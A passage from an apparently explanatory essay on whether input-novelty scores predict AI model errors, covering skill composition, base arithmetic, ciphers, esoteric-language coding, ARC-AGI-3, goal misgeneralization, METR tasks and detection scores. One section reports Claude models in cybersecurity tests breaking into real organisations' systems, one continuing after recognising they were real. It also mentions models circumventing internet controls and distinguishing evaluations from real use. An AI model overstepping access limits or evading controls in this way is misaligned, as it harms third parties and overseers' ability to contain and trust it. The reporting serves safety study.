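After training, accuracy on the separate skills was much higher, often above 69%. On problems that combined two skills, most gains were around six points or less. The two pairs of skills that improved most gained 7.5 and 15 points, but these gains shrank when the researchers replaced one skill in the pair with a related one.

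Some of the combined problems seem to need more than their two parts, though. One pair is finding the greatest common divisor of two integers and finding the roots of a polynomial. The combined problem asks for the greatest common divisor of x⁵ + x³ − x² − 1 and x⁴ − 3x² − 4. The answer is x² + 1, which has no real roots, so a model that looks for shared real roots will find none. It has to factorise both polynomials fully, or realise that the method for integers also works for polynomials. Sun and colleagues excluded problems that a model could solve by applying the two skills in turn, so a model that fails a combined problem may have lacked a third idea.

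He and colleagues used simpler combinations. In a basic task, the model might have to insert 4 at position 2 of the list [1, 2, 3], counting from zero. In a combined task, it has to carry out several insertions and deletions in order. They trained one copy of each model on basic tasks and another on combined tasks, with the same number of training steps and problem lengths of 5 to 10. They then tested both copies on lengths up to 30.

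Training on basic tasks improved the basic skills but helped little or not at all on combined tasks that mixed insertions and deletions. Training on combined tasks improved performance on those tasks, and it worked about as well for the basic tasks as training on them directly. The pattern held for models from three families, with 4 to 8 billion parameters.

Accumulated slips explain part of this, but probably not all. In the hardest tasks, the model had to compute several branches and then merge them. The copy trained on basic tasks was nearly perfect on single steps, yet its accuracy on whole problems soon fell to almost zero. Independent slips would reduce accuracy to 1% over 30 steps only if the model got about 86% of the steps right. He and colleagues suggest that the intermediate results in a long problem differ from the inputs in the basic training tasks. If so, the steps in a new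 combination may be less familiar than they look.

Training on some combinations seems to help models with others. *Composition-RL* (2026) chains two mathematics problems so that solving the second requires the answer to the first. The researchers trained models either on these pairs or on the original separate problems, then tested them on chains of three.

| Model size (parameters) | Trained on separate problems | Trained on chains of two |
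| --- | --- | --- |
| 4 billion | 40% | 69% |
| 8 billion | 46% | 74% |
| 14 billion | 70% | 80% |
| 30 billion | 58% | 78% |

The first column also shows that models can often solve chains of three even when this training included no chains. Their earlier pretraining or fine-tuning may have contained similar problems.

Chains of three are longer than chains of two but have the same structure. Park, Kaur and Arora (2025), in *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?*, tried to separate length from structure with the game Countdown, in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target. With 2, 3, 5 and 7, for example, a player can make 28 as (2 + 5) × (7 − 3) or as 7 + 3 × (2 + 5). The first expression is balanced, and the second is nested on the right. After reinforcement learning, models could handle more numbers than in training, as well as structures they had not seen.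 They learned shallow, balanced structures first, and right-nested ones stayed unreliable, possibly because a model that writes from left to right has to commit to the outer numbers before it has worked out the inner sum.

It is less clear whether reinforcement learning can teach skill combination to a model that has never seen any combinations. He and colleagues cite Yuan and colleagues, who taught a model to apply one string operation to the result of another. According to *Select and Improve* (2026), that model already had the separate skills. But *Select and Improve* reports a different result for chains of algebra problems. Reinforcement learning on chains of three to five parts improved a model whose earlier fine-tuning had included some two-part chains, but not one that had learned only the separate skills.

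One possible explanation is that reinforcement learning can only reward answers that the model already produces occasionally, so if a model never solves a chain, there is nothing to reinforce. Whether a model ever solves one could depend on the type of problem as well as on its earlier training, which might explain why the two experiments disagree.

It is hard to predict from these results how the frontier models of 2026 would perform. Sun and colleagues also tested four leading models from early 2025, including DeepSeek-R1 and o4-mini, and found that accuracy fell from near perfect to near zero as the problems became more complex. Frontier models have become much better at mathematics since then, so the level of complexity at which they fail has probably risen. But a higher score would not show that a newer model is better at new combinations. Its developers may have trained it on many multi-step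 problems, and outsiders can't tell whether those included the combinations in the test without access to the training data.

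## Familiar inputs with unfamiliar tasks or answers

The prompts "Add 27 and 62 in base ten" and "Add 27 and 62 in base nine" both use familiar numbers and wording. In the second, only the rule that decides the right answer is unusual, which makes it an example of task novelty. The base ten answer is 89. In base nine the digits run from 0 to 8, so 7 + 2 is written as 10. Carrying the 1 gives 1 + 2 + 6, which is also written as 10, so the answer is 100.

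### What a novelty score can register

An input's novelty score can't change when only the rule changes, as with the swapped shelter wings. In the base-nine prompt, the rule is part of the text, so the score can change, but the size of that change has little relation to how much the rule affects the answer.

Suppose the score is the number of bits a language model needs to encode the prompt. The two prompts differ only in their last word, so their scores differ by

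log₂ [p("ten" | "Add 27 and 62 in base") / p("nine" | "Add 27 and 62 in base")].

If the model gives "ten" a probability of 0.4 and "nine" 0.01, the difference in surprisal is about 5 bits. Starting the prompt with "Kindly add" could easily raise the surprisal by as much without changing the sum. A threshold strict enough to flag base nine would also flag many polite requests for ordinary arithmetic.

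For a score based on embeddings, let d(x) be the distance from the prompt's embedding e(x) to the nearest document in the corpus. By the triangle inequality, any two prompts x and x′ satisfy

|d(x) − d(x′)| ≤ ‖e(x) − e(x′)‖.

The two prompts are requests for the same sum in a named base, so the embedding model probably puts them close together. If it does, their novelty scores must also be close, whatever the corpus contains.

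A finer embedding could separate the bases, but that wouldn't be enough either. In base eleven the answer to this sum is still 89, because neither column reaches eleven, so a model that ignored the base would be right. In base eight the answer is 111. Whether the base matters for these two numbers is separate from how unusual it is, and working that out takes some arithmetic.

### When the right answer is an unlikely sentence

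*Embers of Autoregression* (2023), a paper on how next-word prediction shapes what language models can do, distinguishes between how common a task is, how probable the input is, and how probable the correct output is. Simple ciphers illustrate the difference well. One example is rot-13, the 13-place letter shift that Zhao and colleagues used, which people use online to hide spoilers. A shift of 12 takes the same work but is much rarer. Models of the time could decode rot-13, though not perfectly, and the paper calls it remarkable that next-word predictors could do it at all.

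It is less obvious why the probability of the output should matter, since a cipher has only one correct decoding. One way to think about it is that the model combines an imperfect reading of the coded letters, x, with its expectations about English text, y:

p(y | x) ∝ p(x | y) · p(y).

Suppose the hidden message is "She left the spare key under the bat", whose last word becomes "ong" in rot-13. The model's reading of the letters favours "bat" over "mat" by 20 to 1. But in English, "mat" is perhaps 1,000 times as common as "bat" after "left the spare key under the". Together these favour "mat" by 50 to 1, so the model writes a fluent but wrong sentence. If the last word had been "zng", the code for "mat", the same model would have decoded it correctly.

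The two coded messages differ by one letter and both look like noise, so a score based on the surface of the input will treat them about equally. They differ in how plausible the decoded sentence is, and nobody knows that until someone has decoded it. Part of the difficulty therefore lies in the answer, which is unknown when the novelty score is computed. Checking the probability of the model's answer afterwards doesn't help here, because the wrong sentence is the more probable one. (Sampling several answers and comparing them is a different kind of estimate, since it uses the output.)

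More careful work should reduce the problem. If a model writes out the alphabet and checks each letter, its reading might favour "bat" by 100,000 to 1, making the overall odds 100 to 1 for "bat". Models that reason before answering should therefore depend less on how probable the output is, though some effect should remain when the message is long or their working is careless.

### Familiar tasks under changed rules

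The base-nine prompt comes from an experiment in *Reasoning or Reciting* (2023), which tests whether models can still do a familiar task when one of its usual assumptions changes. *A Survey of Reasoning with Foundation Models* (2023) describes the design as a function f_w that maps an input x to an output y, given a "world" w. For addition, x is the pair of numbers and w is the base. The experimenter changes w but keeps the same kind of input.

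*Reasoning or Reciting* tested models on two-digit addition in bases 8, 9, 11 and 16. Bases 8 and 16 are fairly common, especially in computing, while 9 and 11 are rare. Addition takes about the same amount of work in each base. With random digits, the chance that the units column produces a carry in base b is (b − 1)/(2b), which is 44% in bases 8 and 9, 45% in bases 10 and 11, and 47% in base 16. If a model does worse in base 9 than in base 8, extra carrying is unlikely to be the reason, and unfamiliarity is a more plausible one.

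The experiment also checked the model's grasp of the base by asking it for the number that follows a given one. In base nine, for example, 20 comes after 18. A model that passes this check and still gets the sum wrong has some grasp of the rule but can't apply it reliably.

The full study had 11 tasks of this kind and tested GPT-4, Claude and PaLM 2, all models from 2023. According to the survey, the models had some abstract skill but often relied on narrow procedures that did not transfer well. A current model can probably convert 27 and 62 from base nine to base ten (25 and 56), add them to get 81, and convert that back to 100 in base nine, or write a line of code to do it. It then needs very little practice at base nine, because it has practised each of these steps a great deal.

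### Programming languages that few people use

Programming allows a larger version of the same test, because the problem can stay the same while the language of the answer changes. Sharma and Chopra (2026) wrote 80 short problems for *EsoLang-Bench* and asked models to solve each one in five esoteric languages, which people mostly invent as jokes or puzzles. Any algorithm that works in Python can in principle be written in all five. The table gives the number of GitHub repositories tagged with each language and the best accuracy any model reached with any prompting method.

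| Language | How programs work | Repositories | Best accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Python | Ordinary text commands | 684,596 | 100% |
| Brainfuck | Eight one-character commands change numbers on a tape | 2,028 | 6.2% |
| Whitespace | Only spaces, tabs and line breaks count | 125 | 0% |
| Befunge-98 | Commands sit on a grid, and execution moves across it in four directions | 86 | 11.2% |
| Unlambda | Functions act on other functions, with no variables | 25 | 1.2% |
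| Shakespeare | Characters in a play calculate by talking to each other | 11 | 2.5% |

The models were GPT-5.4, o4-mini, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Qwen3-235B and Kimi K2.5. Every prompt included documentation for the language, and a program had to pass six tests to count as correct. In Python, GPT-5.4 and Gemini solved all 80 problems, while Qwen and Kimi solved 79. In the esoteric languages, the only problems any model solved were among the 20 easiest, which include adding two integers and reversing a string.

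Extra help made little difference. Three worked examples raised accuracy by 0.8 percentage points on average. In the best result, GPT-5.4 solved 9 of the 20 easy problems in Befunge-98 when it could revise its program up to five times using feedback from the interpreter (the software that runs the program). The feedback was generous, since it included the inputs and expected outputs of the scoring tests.

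Sharma and Chopra think the most likely explanation is that the models were trained on very little code in these languages, and that developers have no commercial reason to add more. That fits the gap between Python and the other languages, but not the differences among the five esoteric ones. Befunge-98 has the best accuracy but fewer repositories than Whitespace, which has the worst accuracy. Across the five, the rank correlation between number of repositories and best accuracy is only 0.1. Sharma and Chopra group Befunge-98 with Brainfuck as the better-represented pair, but their own counts do not support this. Five languages are too few for a firm conclusion, and repository tags are a crude measure of what is in a model's training data.

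The models failed to write valid Whitespace because they included visible characters, such as an introduction in English or the marks that set off a block of code, even when the prompt told them to use none. Sharma and Chopra also checked whether tokenisers could cause the failure by merging runs of spaces and tabs. They found that current tokenisers keep the characters separate and can reproduce a correct program exactly.

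The languages might also simply be hard to program in. Sharma and Chopra reply that models solve Olympiad mathematics problems, so difficulty alone shouldn't lower accuracy this much. But the difficulty of an Olympiad proof is in finding an idea, whereas a Brainfuck program needs hundreds or thousands of symbols in exactly the right order to express an idea that is trivial in Python. Sharma and Chopra also report no results for ordinary human programmers. One of the researchers wrote solutions to most of the problems using the same documentation, but could test them in an interpreter along the way.

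### The same model with better tools

A June 2026 follow-up, *Frontier Coding Agents Use Metaprogramming to Adapt to Unfamiliar Programming Languages* (Sharma, Thorat and Chopra), gave models the same help. It tested six coding agents, which are models that can edit files and run commands, on four of the languages. The agents could run their programs as often as they liked before submitting, and had three submissions per problem. GPT-5.4's score rose from 6.2% to 98.8% on Brainfuck, from 11.2% to 100% on Befunge-98, from 2.5% to 100% on Shakespeare, and from 0% to 100% on Whitespace.

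As recently as March, the EsoLang-Bench project page listed 13.8% on Brainfuck, by OpenAI's coding agent Codex, as the best result for any language. According to the page, running programs only partly made up for missing training data.

Both experiments used GPT-5.4, so a lack of training data cannot by itself explain the model's earlier failures. That lack could still be why the model needed so much help. The experiments differ in several ways, including how many times the model could run its code and whether it could reuse work from earlier problems, so the comparison doesn't show which change mattered most.

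Brainfuck allows a cleaner comparison. The strongest agents usually wrote a Python program to generate the Brainfuck code instead of writing it themselves. When Sharma and colleagues banned this, GPT-5.4 fell from 79 solved problems to 29 and Claude Opus 4.6 from 64 to 27. Letting the agents write the generator in JavaScript or Rust kept most of the benefit, so they needed some language they already knew well.

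One of Opus 4.6's attempts shows why this helps. To add two integers, it first wrote 1,884 bytes of Brainfuck by hand, which failed. It then wrote a Python generator whose 24,500-byte output passed every test. As with the cipher, much of the difficulty was in producing an unfamiliar answer. The generator let the model write an ordinary Python program instead of a very long string of a kind it has rarely seen.

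Tools and feedback were not enough for the weaker agents. Kimi K2.5 solved only 5% of the Brainfuck problems, and agents that did badly with three test runs per problem still did badly with unlimited runs. Written advice to use a generator barely helped. But when Sharma and colleagues supplied a small library of Python helpers, Claude Sonnet 4.6 went from 12 solved Brainfuck problems to 64, and GPT-5.4 mini from 5 to 53. Claude Haiku 4.5 stayed near the bottom even with the library. These differences are hard to see on ordinary coding tests such as SWE-bench Verified, which uses real software repositories. The six agents are within 6.6 points of each other on that test, compared with 88 points apart on the esoteric languages.

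Sharma and Chopra suggest measuring how much scarcity contributes by inventing a small language and varying how much of it a model sees in training. This would separate the effect of scarcity from the effect of the language being awkward, much as retraining CLIP separated the effect of similar images from how easy the pictures were.

A request to reverse a string in Whitespace is about equally unfamiliar in the two experiments, yet GPT-5.4 failed every such problem in one and solved them all in the other. A detector based on a novelty score would have been wrong about one of the two setups, whatever threshold it used.

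### Games with unstated rules

ARC Prize, a nonprofit that builds tests of how well AI systems learn new tasks, goes further and leaves the rule out of the prompt. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) describes 135 small games in which the player sees a 64-by-64 grid of coloured cells and can press a few keys or select a cell. Nobody explains the controls or the goal. All the games use the same input format, so a player who has seen a few knows what to expect on the screen but has to work out each game's rules by experimenting.

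The designers wanted every game to be unlike existing video games and unlike the others in the set. To test for similarity between two games, they asked whether a single program could solve both while being at least 50% shorter than two separate solutions joined together. If P₁ and P₂ are the separate programs and P₁₂ solves both, the games are too similar when

|P₁₂| ≤ ½ (|P₁| + |P₂|).

This test compares the games' rules instead of their appearance, as a measure of task novelty should. But it is very lenient. A program that solves both games also solves each of them, so if P₁ and P₂ are as short as possible, P₁₂ can't be shorter than the longer of the two. The condition can then hold only if P₁ and P₂ are equally long and P₁₂ is no longer than either, as when the games are identical. People rarely write the shortest possible program, so in practice the test may flag somewhat more than exact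 copies. It also requires solutions to both games, so it can't be used to score the novelty of a new prompt.

Ten people tried each game, and ARC Prize kept only the games that at least two of them finished. An AI system's score on a level is (h/a)², where a is the number of actions it takes and h is a human baseline, with a cap for unusually efficient play. A system that needs twice as many actions as the baseline gets 25%. The total score is an average that gives later levels more weight. A total of 60% therefore doesn't mean that the system finished 60% of the games.

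When ARC-AGI-3 was released in March 2026, the best model on the 55 games that ARC Prize uses to test commercial systems was Claude Opus 4.6, which scored 0.50%. In September 2026, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reported that GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% with the Standard harness and 99.9% with the Provider Adapter harness. A harness is the software that passes information between the game and the model. The Standard harness lets the model carry forward notes it chooses to write. The Provider Adapter also preserves the model's private reasoning between moves and condenses long histories, using features that OpenAI designed.

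The choice of harness clearly matters a lot, even though it doesn't change how new the games are. In July, OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) had described the same effect in an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. The official harness at the time discarded the model's reasoning after each move and eventually dropped the oldest moves too. On the 25 public games, keeping the reasoning and condensing the history raised the model's score from 13.3% to 38.3%. So a good part of its apparent inability to learn new rules came from being unable to remember them. According to The Decoder, ARC Prize responded that official scores leave out provider-specific settings to keep comparisons fair.

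### General skill or practice at similar games

Astra's score may mean that it has become good at working out unfamiliar tasks, and there is decent evidence for this. The private games are harder than the public ones, and their designers intended them to be out-of-distribution relative to the public set, with few mechanics in common. With the Provider Adapter, Astra used fewer actions than the median human on 96% of levels, so it wasn't succeeding by trying everything. It also recorded where objects were and what each control did, in a compact algebraic shorthand that it made up during play.

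The other reading is that OpenAI trained Astra on many similar games. *ARC-AGI-3* argues that something like this happened with the two earlier ARC-AGI tests, which used static grid puzzles. A developer can have a model generate and solve millions of puzzles, check the solutions automatically, and train on the reasoning that succeeded. As evidence, the paper cites a test of Google's Gemini 3 in which the prompt contained only numbers and didn't mention ARC-AGI, but the model's reasoning referred to the correct ARC colour for each number. This shows that the model had learned the puzzles' format, but not that anyone deliberately trained it to solve them.

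Keeping the games private prevents sample contamination but not domain contamination. Making them out-of-distribution relative to the public set doesn't prevent domain contamination either, since a developer can invent games that resemble the private set more closely than the public games do. ARC Prize says its official leaderboard is for systems without special preparation, but outsiders can't verify that a closed model had none.

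Some of the evidence could support either reading. Astra's notes show it working out rules during play, but a model might learn to take such notes by practicing on thousands of similar games. Astra still scored 96.7% with the Provider Adapter when its reasoning effort was set to "none". According to *ARC-AGI-3*, models that don't reason at test time can only retrieve and blend patterns from their training data. If that were right, the score would suggest that the games were not very new to Astra. But Astra could still write notes and learn from the result of each move, so it may have done the necessary reasoning that way.

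Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* reports a different criticism, that Astra's record scores depend on heavy prompt optimisation. This objection seems weak against the ARC-AGI-3 results. The 62.7% score came from the minimal harness that ARC Prize uses for every provider, and the extra features in the Provider Adapter manage memory and contain no strategies for the games. Hand-built strategies also transfer poorly between games. A harness that Duke researchers built with knowledge of a few public games raised Opus 4.6 from 0% to 97.1% in one game but left it at 0% in another.

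ARC Prize calls Astra's result a step change but doesn't claim that it shows general intelligence, since the games are deterministic and have fixed goals. The two readings could also both be true, because practice on many games could produce a real skill at discovering rules, just as practice on some combinations helped models with others. It would then be unclear how far that skill extends. A good test would keep the hidden rules and change everything else, for instance by replacing the coloured grid with unfamiliar laboratory software. A large drop in performance would suggest that Astra had mostly learned how grid games work.

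## Familiar text in unfamiliar situations

A wrong move in an ARC-AGI-3 game wastes a few actions and changes nothing outside the game. An agent that runs commands on real computers can do lasting damage with a command that was right the last hundred times. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) mentions an agent with remote access to its user's machine that made unintended changes and left the computer unusable.

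The right response to a command depends on circumstances that its text leaves out, such as which tools and permissions the agent has, who will feel the effects, whether anyone can undo them, how long the job runs, and whether the job is an exercise. Situational novelty means that the text is familiar but these circumstances are unlike those in training.

### One command on two systems

Suppose a shop keeps its orders in a database and has a practice copy full of invented orders. An agent regularly empties the practice copy so developers can start over. One day it gets the same request while connected to the live database, where the same command would delete real orders.

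| What the agent sees besides the request | What it is connected to | Right action |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The database name "shop-test" | The practice copy | Run the command |
| The database name "shop-live" | The live database | Ask first |
| No name, but it can look one up | Either | Look it up, then decide |
| The name "shop-test", which someone has given to the wrong database | The live database | Ask first, though nothing it sees suggests this |

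When the name is "shop-live", the input contains the fact that matters, but only as one common word in place of another, so a novelty score will hardly change, as with the base-nine sum. When there is no name, the agent can find the missing fact, which the cat-and-dog classifier could never do.

The wrong name is like the swapped shelter wings, because the input x is the same as for the practice copy. The most that a monitor can learn from the text is

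P(live | x) = (sessions with input x on the live database) / (all sessions with input x).

If someone has mixed up the names in one of 500 sessions, then judging by the text alone, each session has a 0.2% chance of being the affected one. Whether that is low enough to go ahead depends on how disruptive it is to ask and how harmful it would be to lose the orders. To identify the bad session, the monitor needs information beyond the text, such as the server's address and a list of live systems.

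### Running past the coin

An agent can also ignore an important fact that it can observe, because that fact never made a difference in training. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) demonstrated this with a simple video game called CoinRun. The agent starts at the left of a level, has to avoid enemies and obstacles, and gets a reward for reaching a coin. In training, the coin was always at the right-hand end. When the researchers moved it to random places, the agent generally ignored it and ran to the end of the level.

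Running right and going for the coin earned the same reward in every training level, so the reward could not distinguish between them, just as test loss could not distinguish between the two models of the toy language.

Langosco and colleagues call this goal misgeneralization. They counted it separately from capability failures, in which the agent dies or gets stuck. An agent that runs past the coin still avoids the enemies and finishes the level, so a monitor that checks whether it plays competently will not detect the failure.

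They made the point more exact in a small grid world. For each path τ, they calculated its probability under a mixture of goal-seeking policies, p_agt(τ), and under a mixture of arbitrary ones, p_dev(τ). (A policy is a rule for choosing moves.) With even odds beforehand, the chance that the path came from a goal-seeking policy is

p_agt(τ) / (p_agt(τ) + p_dev(τ)).

This was 0.9999 both for a policy that reached the goal wherever it was and for one that walked to where the goal used to be. It was 0.07 for a policy that got stuck.

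The CoinRun agent's critic, the component that estimates future reward, would have given no better warning. Across 950 images, its estimate was much higher at the end of a level than elsewhere, and a visible coin made no discernible difference.

Even the success rate can mislead, because an agent that ignores the coin will often bump into it on its way through the level. In a later replication, *CoinRun* (2023), the trained agent got the moved coin in 59.13% of levels, while a baseline agent got it in 55.50%. The small difference may only mean that the trained agent was better at staying alive.

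Langosco and colleagues did not test a novelty score. One based on the image might well have flagged a coin in the middle of a level, because none appeared there in training. But the score would have been just as high for an agent that went to the coin as for one that went to the end of the level. A monitor could distinguish the two only if it had information about the designers' goal, which was to reach the coin.

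In another of their games, the agent collects keys and uses them to open chests, but gets a reward only for opening chests. Training levels had twice as many chests as keys. In test levels with the same kinds of objects but twice as many keys as chests, the agent went out of its way to collect every key before opening the last chest, although half the keys were useless.

The CoinRun agent was easy to fix. It did far better when just 2% of the training levels had a randomly placed coin. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) found that an agent trained with coins spread over the last fifth of the level could find them anywhere. But someone first has to realise that the coin's position might matter. An agent with access to a company's computers encounters a great many such details, and it is hard to guess which of them stayed fixed during training.

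### Long and messy jobs

Current agents are mostly language models with tools, and much of the evidence about them comes from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, gave models 170 tasks, mostly in software, and timed skilled people on most of them. They modelled an agent's chance of success as

p(success) = σ(β · (log h − log t)),

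where t is the time a person needs and σ is a function that turns any number into a probability. The constant β sets how steeply success falls with length, and h is the agent's 50% time horizon, the length at which it succeeds half the time. The tasks on which a model succeeded 80% of the time were only a quarter to a sixth as long. In experiments cited in *The Ineliminable Anchor* (2026), a model's earlier errors made its later steps less accurate, although Qwen3 stayed relatively stable over 100 turns when it reasoned before answering.

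Kwa and colleagues also rated the longer tasks on 16 "messiness" factors. Several describe the situation more than the request: whether an early mistake could permanently harm the result, whether the agent can easily return to the starting state, whether the environment changes by itself, and whether the task needs real-time coordination. Among tasks of the same length, each additional factor was associated with a success rate about 8.1% lower. The tasks had 3.2 factors on average and never more than 8, while a task like writing a good research paper would have at least 9. Transformer's critical article *Against the METR graph* points out that no model had a success rate above 30% on the messier half of the tasks.

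Messiness did not seem to stop models from improving, though. Their success rate on tasks that take people less than an hour rose by 40 percentage points between January 2023 and May 2025, in both the messier and the tidier half of those tasks.

The 8.1% figure is for the total of 16 factors, only one of which is a novel situation, so it does not isolate the effect of an unfamiliar situation. Kwa and colleagues also warn that they picked factors they expected to trouble the models of the time.

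One of their experiments shows how hard it is to guess what will make a task harder for a model. They took a task that involves finding a fact in a folder of documents, gave the files and folders meaningless names, and removed the name of the relevant report from the prompt. People took 53 minutes instead of 24, but the success rate of OpenAI's o1 rose from 34% to 50%. The original prompt mentioned the "AR report", while the file was called "ARA report". The model often searched for the exact phrase, found nothing and guessed. Without the name, it searched more widely.

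Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 METR tasks and found that difficulty for AI systems hardly rises as human completion time increases from 2 to 30 minutes. METR had no valid measurement of human time for 29% of the tasks, so those times were expert estimates. Time horizons are also 40 to 100 times shorter for visual computer use than for software tasks, according to METR (2026). By early 2026 the best models had nearly exhausted the expanded set of tasks, according to METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026), and METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* now marks measurements above 16 hours as unreliable.

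The bigger limitation for situational novelty is that every task is an exercise. METR designs the tasks to be self-contained and clearly specified, and none involves a conversation with a person over several turns. The right action on the live database was to ask first, but agents in METR's tasks have nobody to ask, so the results measure how often they complete a job, not whether they would stop when they should. A monitor would need to know what the agent can break and whether anyone can repair it, and the request may not include either piece of information.

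### Telling a test from real use

Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026), in *EvalDetectBench*, measured more directly whether models can tell evaluations from real use. They showed 12 models 746 transcripts, 413 from evaluations and 333 from real use. After each transcript, they asked up to five questions, such as whether the interaction was more likely to come from a benchmark or a live product, and used the share of "evaluation" answers as the score.

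The AUROC ranged from 0.76 to 0.89, and the newest model in each of the three closed families did best. Li and colleagues treat these figures as an upper bound on what a model would notice without being asked, provided it answers honestly.

Some of the cues had little to do with testing. Six models judged how realistic one another's transcripts of real use were, and all six rated those by Claude Opus 4.5 the highest. Which model wrote a transcript explained 11.25% of the variation in scores. Chats also made up 76% of the evaluations, compared with 56% of the real interactions. A model could therefore do fairly well at telling tests from real use by recognising a style or a type of task, but it might then mistake a tidy request from a real customer for a test.

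*UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026), from the UK government's AI Security Institute, separates a model's awareness of being tested into awareness that comes from the task and awareness that comes from the environment. More realistic software can help disguise the environment, but the task is harder to disguise. Many safety tests involve high-stakes jobs that people probably don't yet give to models, so a model has good reason to suspect a test. If people start giving models those jobs, the same suspicion will be wrong.

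A model may also detect the difference between tests and real use without mentioning it. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) trained linear probes, which are simple formulas applied to a model's internal activations, on six open models. At the best layer of each model, the probe separated test prompts from real ones with an AUROC above 0.7. Some developers instead count how often a model mentions being tested. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) found similar rates in most of its safety tests and in real use, but warns that the absence of such mentions is not evidence that the model is unaware.

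A model's reasoning about its situation can change its behavior. *Xeno-Interpretability* (2026) describes experiments in which reasoning about being tested reduced covert actions, and removing that reasoning increased them. Li and colleagues also raise the opposite possibility, that a model behaves badly because it concludes that nothing in a simulation has consequences.

### Tests that reached real systems

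In July 2026, Anthropic found cases where models had mistaken real systems for part of a test. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes a review of 141,006 evaluation runs. In six of them, Claude models had gained unauthorised access to the systems of three real organisations. The models were doing capture-the-flag exercises, which require them to break into a fictional network and find hidden information. Anthropic had told the models in the prompt that the environment was a simulation without internet access, but they did have access because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and the environment's provider.

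This resembles the database with the wrong name, because the prompt gave a false description of the situation. But signs that the targets were real did appear during the runs, and according to Anthropic the three models responded to them differently:

- Claude Opus 4.7 eventually recognised in all four of its runs that the system was real, and carried on. In two of the runs it reasoned that the real company must be part of the exercise.
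- Claude Mythos 5 noted early on that its plan would not be acceptable on the real internet. It then decided that it was in a simulation, partly because the date on the systems was in 2026, and never revisited that conclusion.
- An internal research model assumed for most of its run that the systems were simulated. It later worked out that one of them had no connection to the exercise, concluded that it was real, and stopped.

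Anthropic does not explain why Mythos 5 treated the date as wrong. One plausible reason is that little or none of the model's training text came from 2026. If so, the date was unfamiliar, and the model mistakenly classified it as incorrect. A novelty score would not have helped, because every correct date that year would have raised it.

Anthropic's account includes no novelty scores, so we can't tell from it whether the inputs in these six runs were more unusual than those in the other 141,000. The prompts may well have been ordinary, since most of Anthropic's cybersecurity evaluations have no internet access and include this fact in the prompt. A realistic target isn't clear evidence of unusual input either, because such tests often include realistic details. It is also too early to conclude that newer models handle these situations better. Anthropic warns that this was not a controlled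 comparison, and the three models faced different scenarios and clues.

To catch the problem at the start, a monitor would have needed to know which systems belonged to the exercise and whether the machines could reach any others. Anthropic says it would have helped to check all the routes to the internet beforehand and watch the logs in real time. But a configuration check is not always enough. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes an incident in which models circumvented the controls meant to keep them off the internet.

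Later in the runs, a monitor could have learned more from the models' written reasoning than from their inputs. Opus 4.7 had identified its target as real, and Mythos 5 had raised the possibility. Either remark would have been a good reason to pause the run and have someone check the network.

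## Whether input novelty scores find a model's errors

A novelty score works as a warning only if the inputs it flags are the ones the model gets wrong. The score has to separate unfamiliar inputs from familiar ones, and the unfamiliar ones have to account for a large share of the mistakes. Most detection research has tested only whether scores can separate the two kinds of input, which has itself proved surprisingly difficult.

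### Scores based on probability

The simplest score for text is how improbable a language model finds it. Unlike searches and word counts, this needs no access to the corpus. The likelihood of a text, p(x), is the product of the probabilities the model gives its tokens. Perplexity averages over the tokens instead:

perplexity(x) = exp(−(1/T) Σ log p(x_t | x_1, …, x_{t−1})),

where T is the number of tokens. A perplexity of 20 means the text was about as hard to predict as a series of choices among 20 equally likely tokens.

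Without the averaging, the score depends mostly on length. Suppose a model's average loss is 3 bits per token on a 300-token forum post and 5 bits per token on a 10-token film review. The post has a likelihood of 2⁻⁹⁰⁰ and the review 2⁻⁵⁰, so the post looks far more unusual, even though its tokens were easier to predict on average.

Zhang, Xiao and colleagues (2024) ran into this problem in *Your Finetuned Large Language Model is Already a Powerful Out-of-distribution Detector*. They treated newsgroup posts as in-distribution and sentences from film reviews, which were much shorter, as out-of-distribution. With Llama 2 7B, likelihood gave an AUROC of 0.008, which means it ranked the two kinds of text in almost exactly the wrong order.

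Perplexity corrects for length, but it still doesn't separate strange text from text that is hard to predict for ordinary reasons. A list of phone numbers has high perplexity no matter how many such lists the corpus contains, and a sentence repeated fifty times has low perplexity even though people hardly ever write like that.

Zhang and colleagues' solution is to compare two models, a base model and a copy fine-tuned on the familiar text. The score is the likelihood ratio

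S(x) = p_base(x) / p_tuned(x).

Phone numbers are hard for both models to predict, so that difficulty largely cancels, and the score mostly measures how much fine-tuning changed the probability of the text. If a bank fine-tunes a model on its customers' messages, a question about overdraft fees becomes more likely and gets a low score, while a request for a sonnet probably becomes less likely and gets a high one.

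There is also a statistical argument for using a ratio. If we knew the distribution of foreign inputs, p_out, the best possible test would use the ratio p_out(x)/p_in(x), where p_in is the familiar distribution. The base model stands in for p_out, on the assumption that foreign inputs will be ordinary human language. The table gives AUROCs for Llama 2 7B fine-tuned without any foreign examples.

| Familiar text | Foreign text | Likelihood | Likelihood ratio |
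| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Newsgroup posts | Sentences from film reviews | 0.008 | 1.000 |
| Newsgroup posts | Full film reviews | 0.755 | 1.000 |
| Requests to an assistant (CLINC150) | Requests outside its scope | 0.821 | 0.917 |
| Enron emails | Spam | 0.721 | 0.991 |
| Text messages | Spam | 0.960 | 0.866 |

The last row is an exception because spammers often misspell words on purpose to get past filters. The base model also assigns these misspellings low probability, so dividing by its probability cancels the signal that distinguishes spam.

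The likelihood ratio requires a narrow reference distribution. The bank has one, but the developer of a general-purpose assistant may not. To identify inputs unfamiliar to the base model itself, the developer would need an even broader model to compare it with.

### Scores based on what happens inside the network

Other scores use the numbers a network computes on the way to its answer. The Mahalanobis distance starts from e(x), the features in a classifier's second-to-last layer. For each class c, the detector averages the features of the training examples to get μ_c. It also computes a covariance matrix Σ, which describes how the features spread around those averages. The score is the distance to the nearest class,

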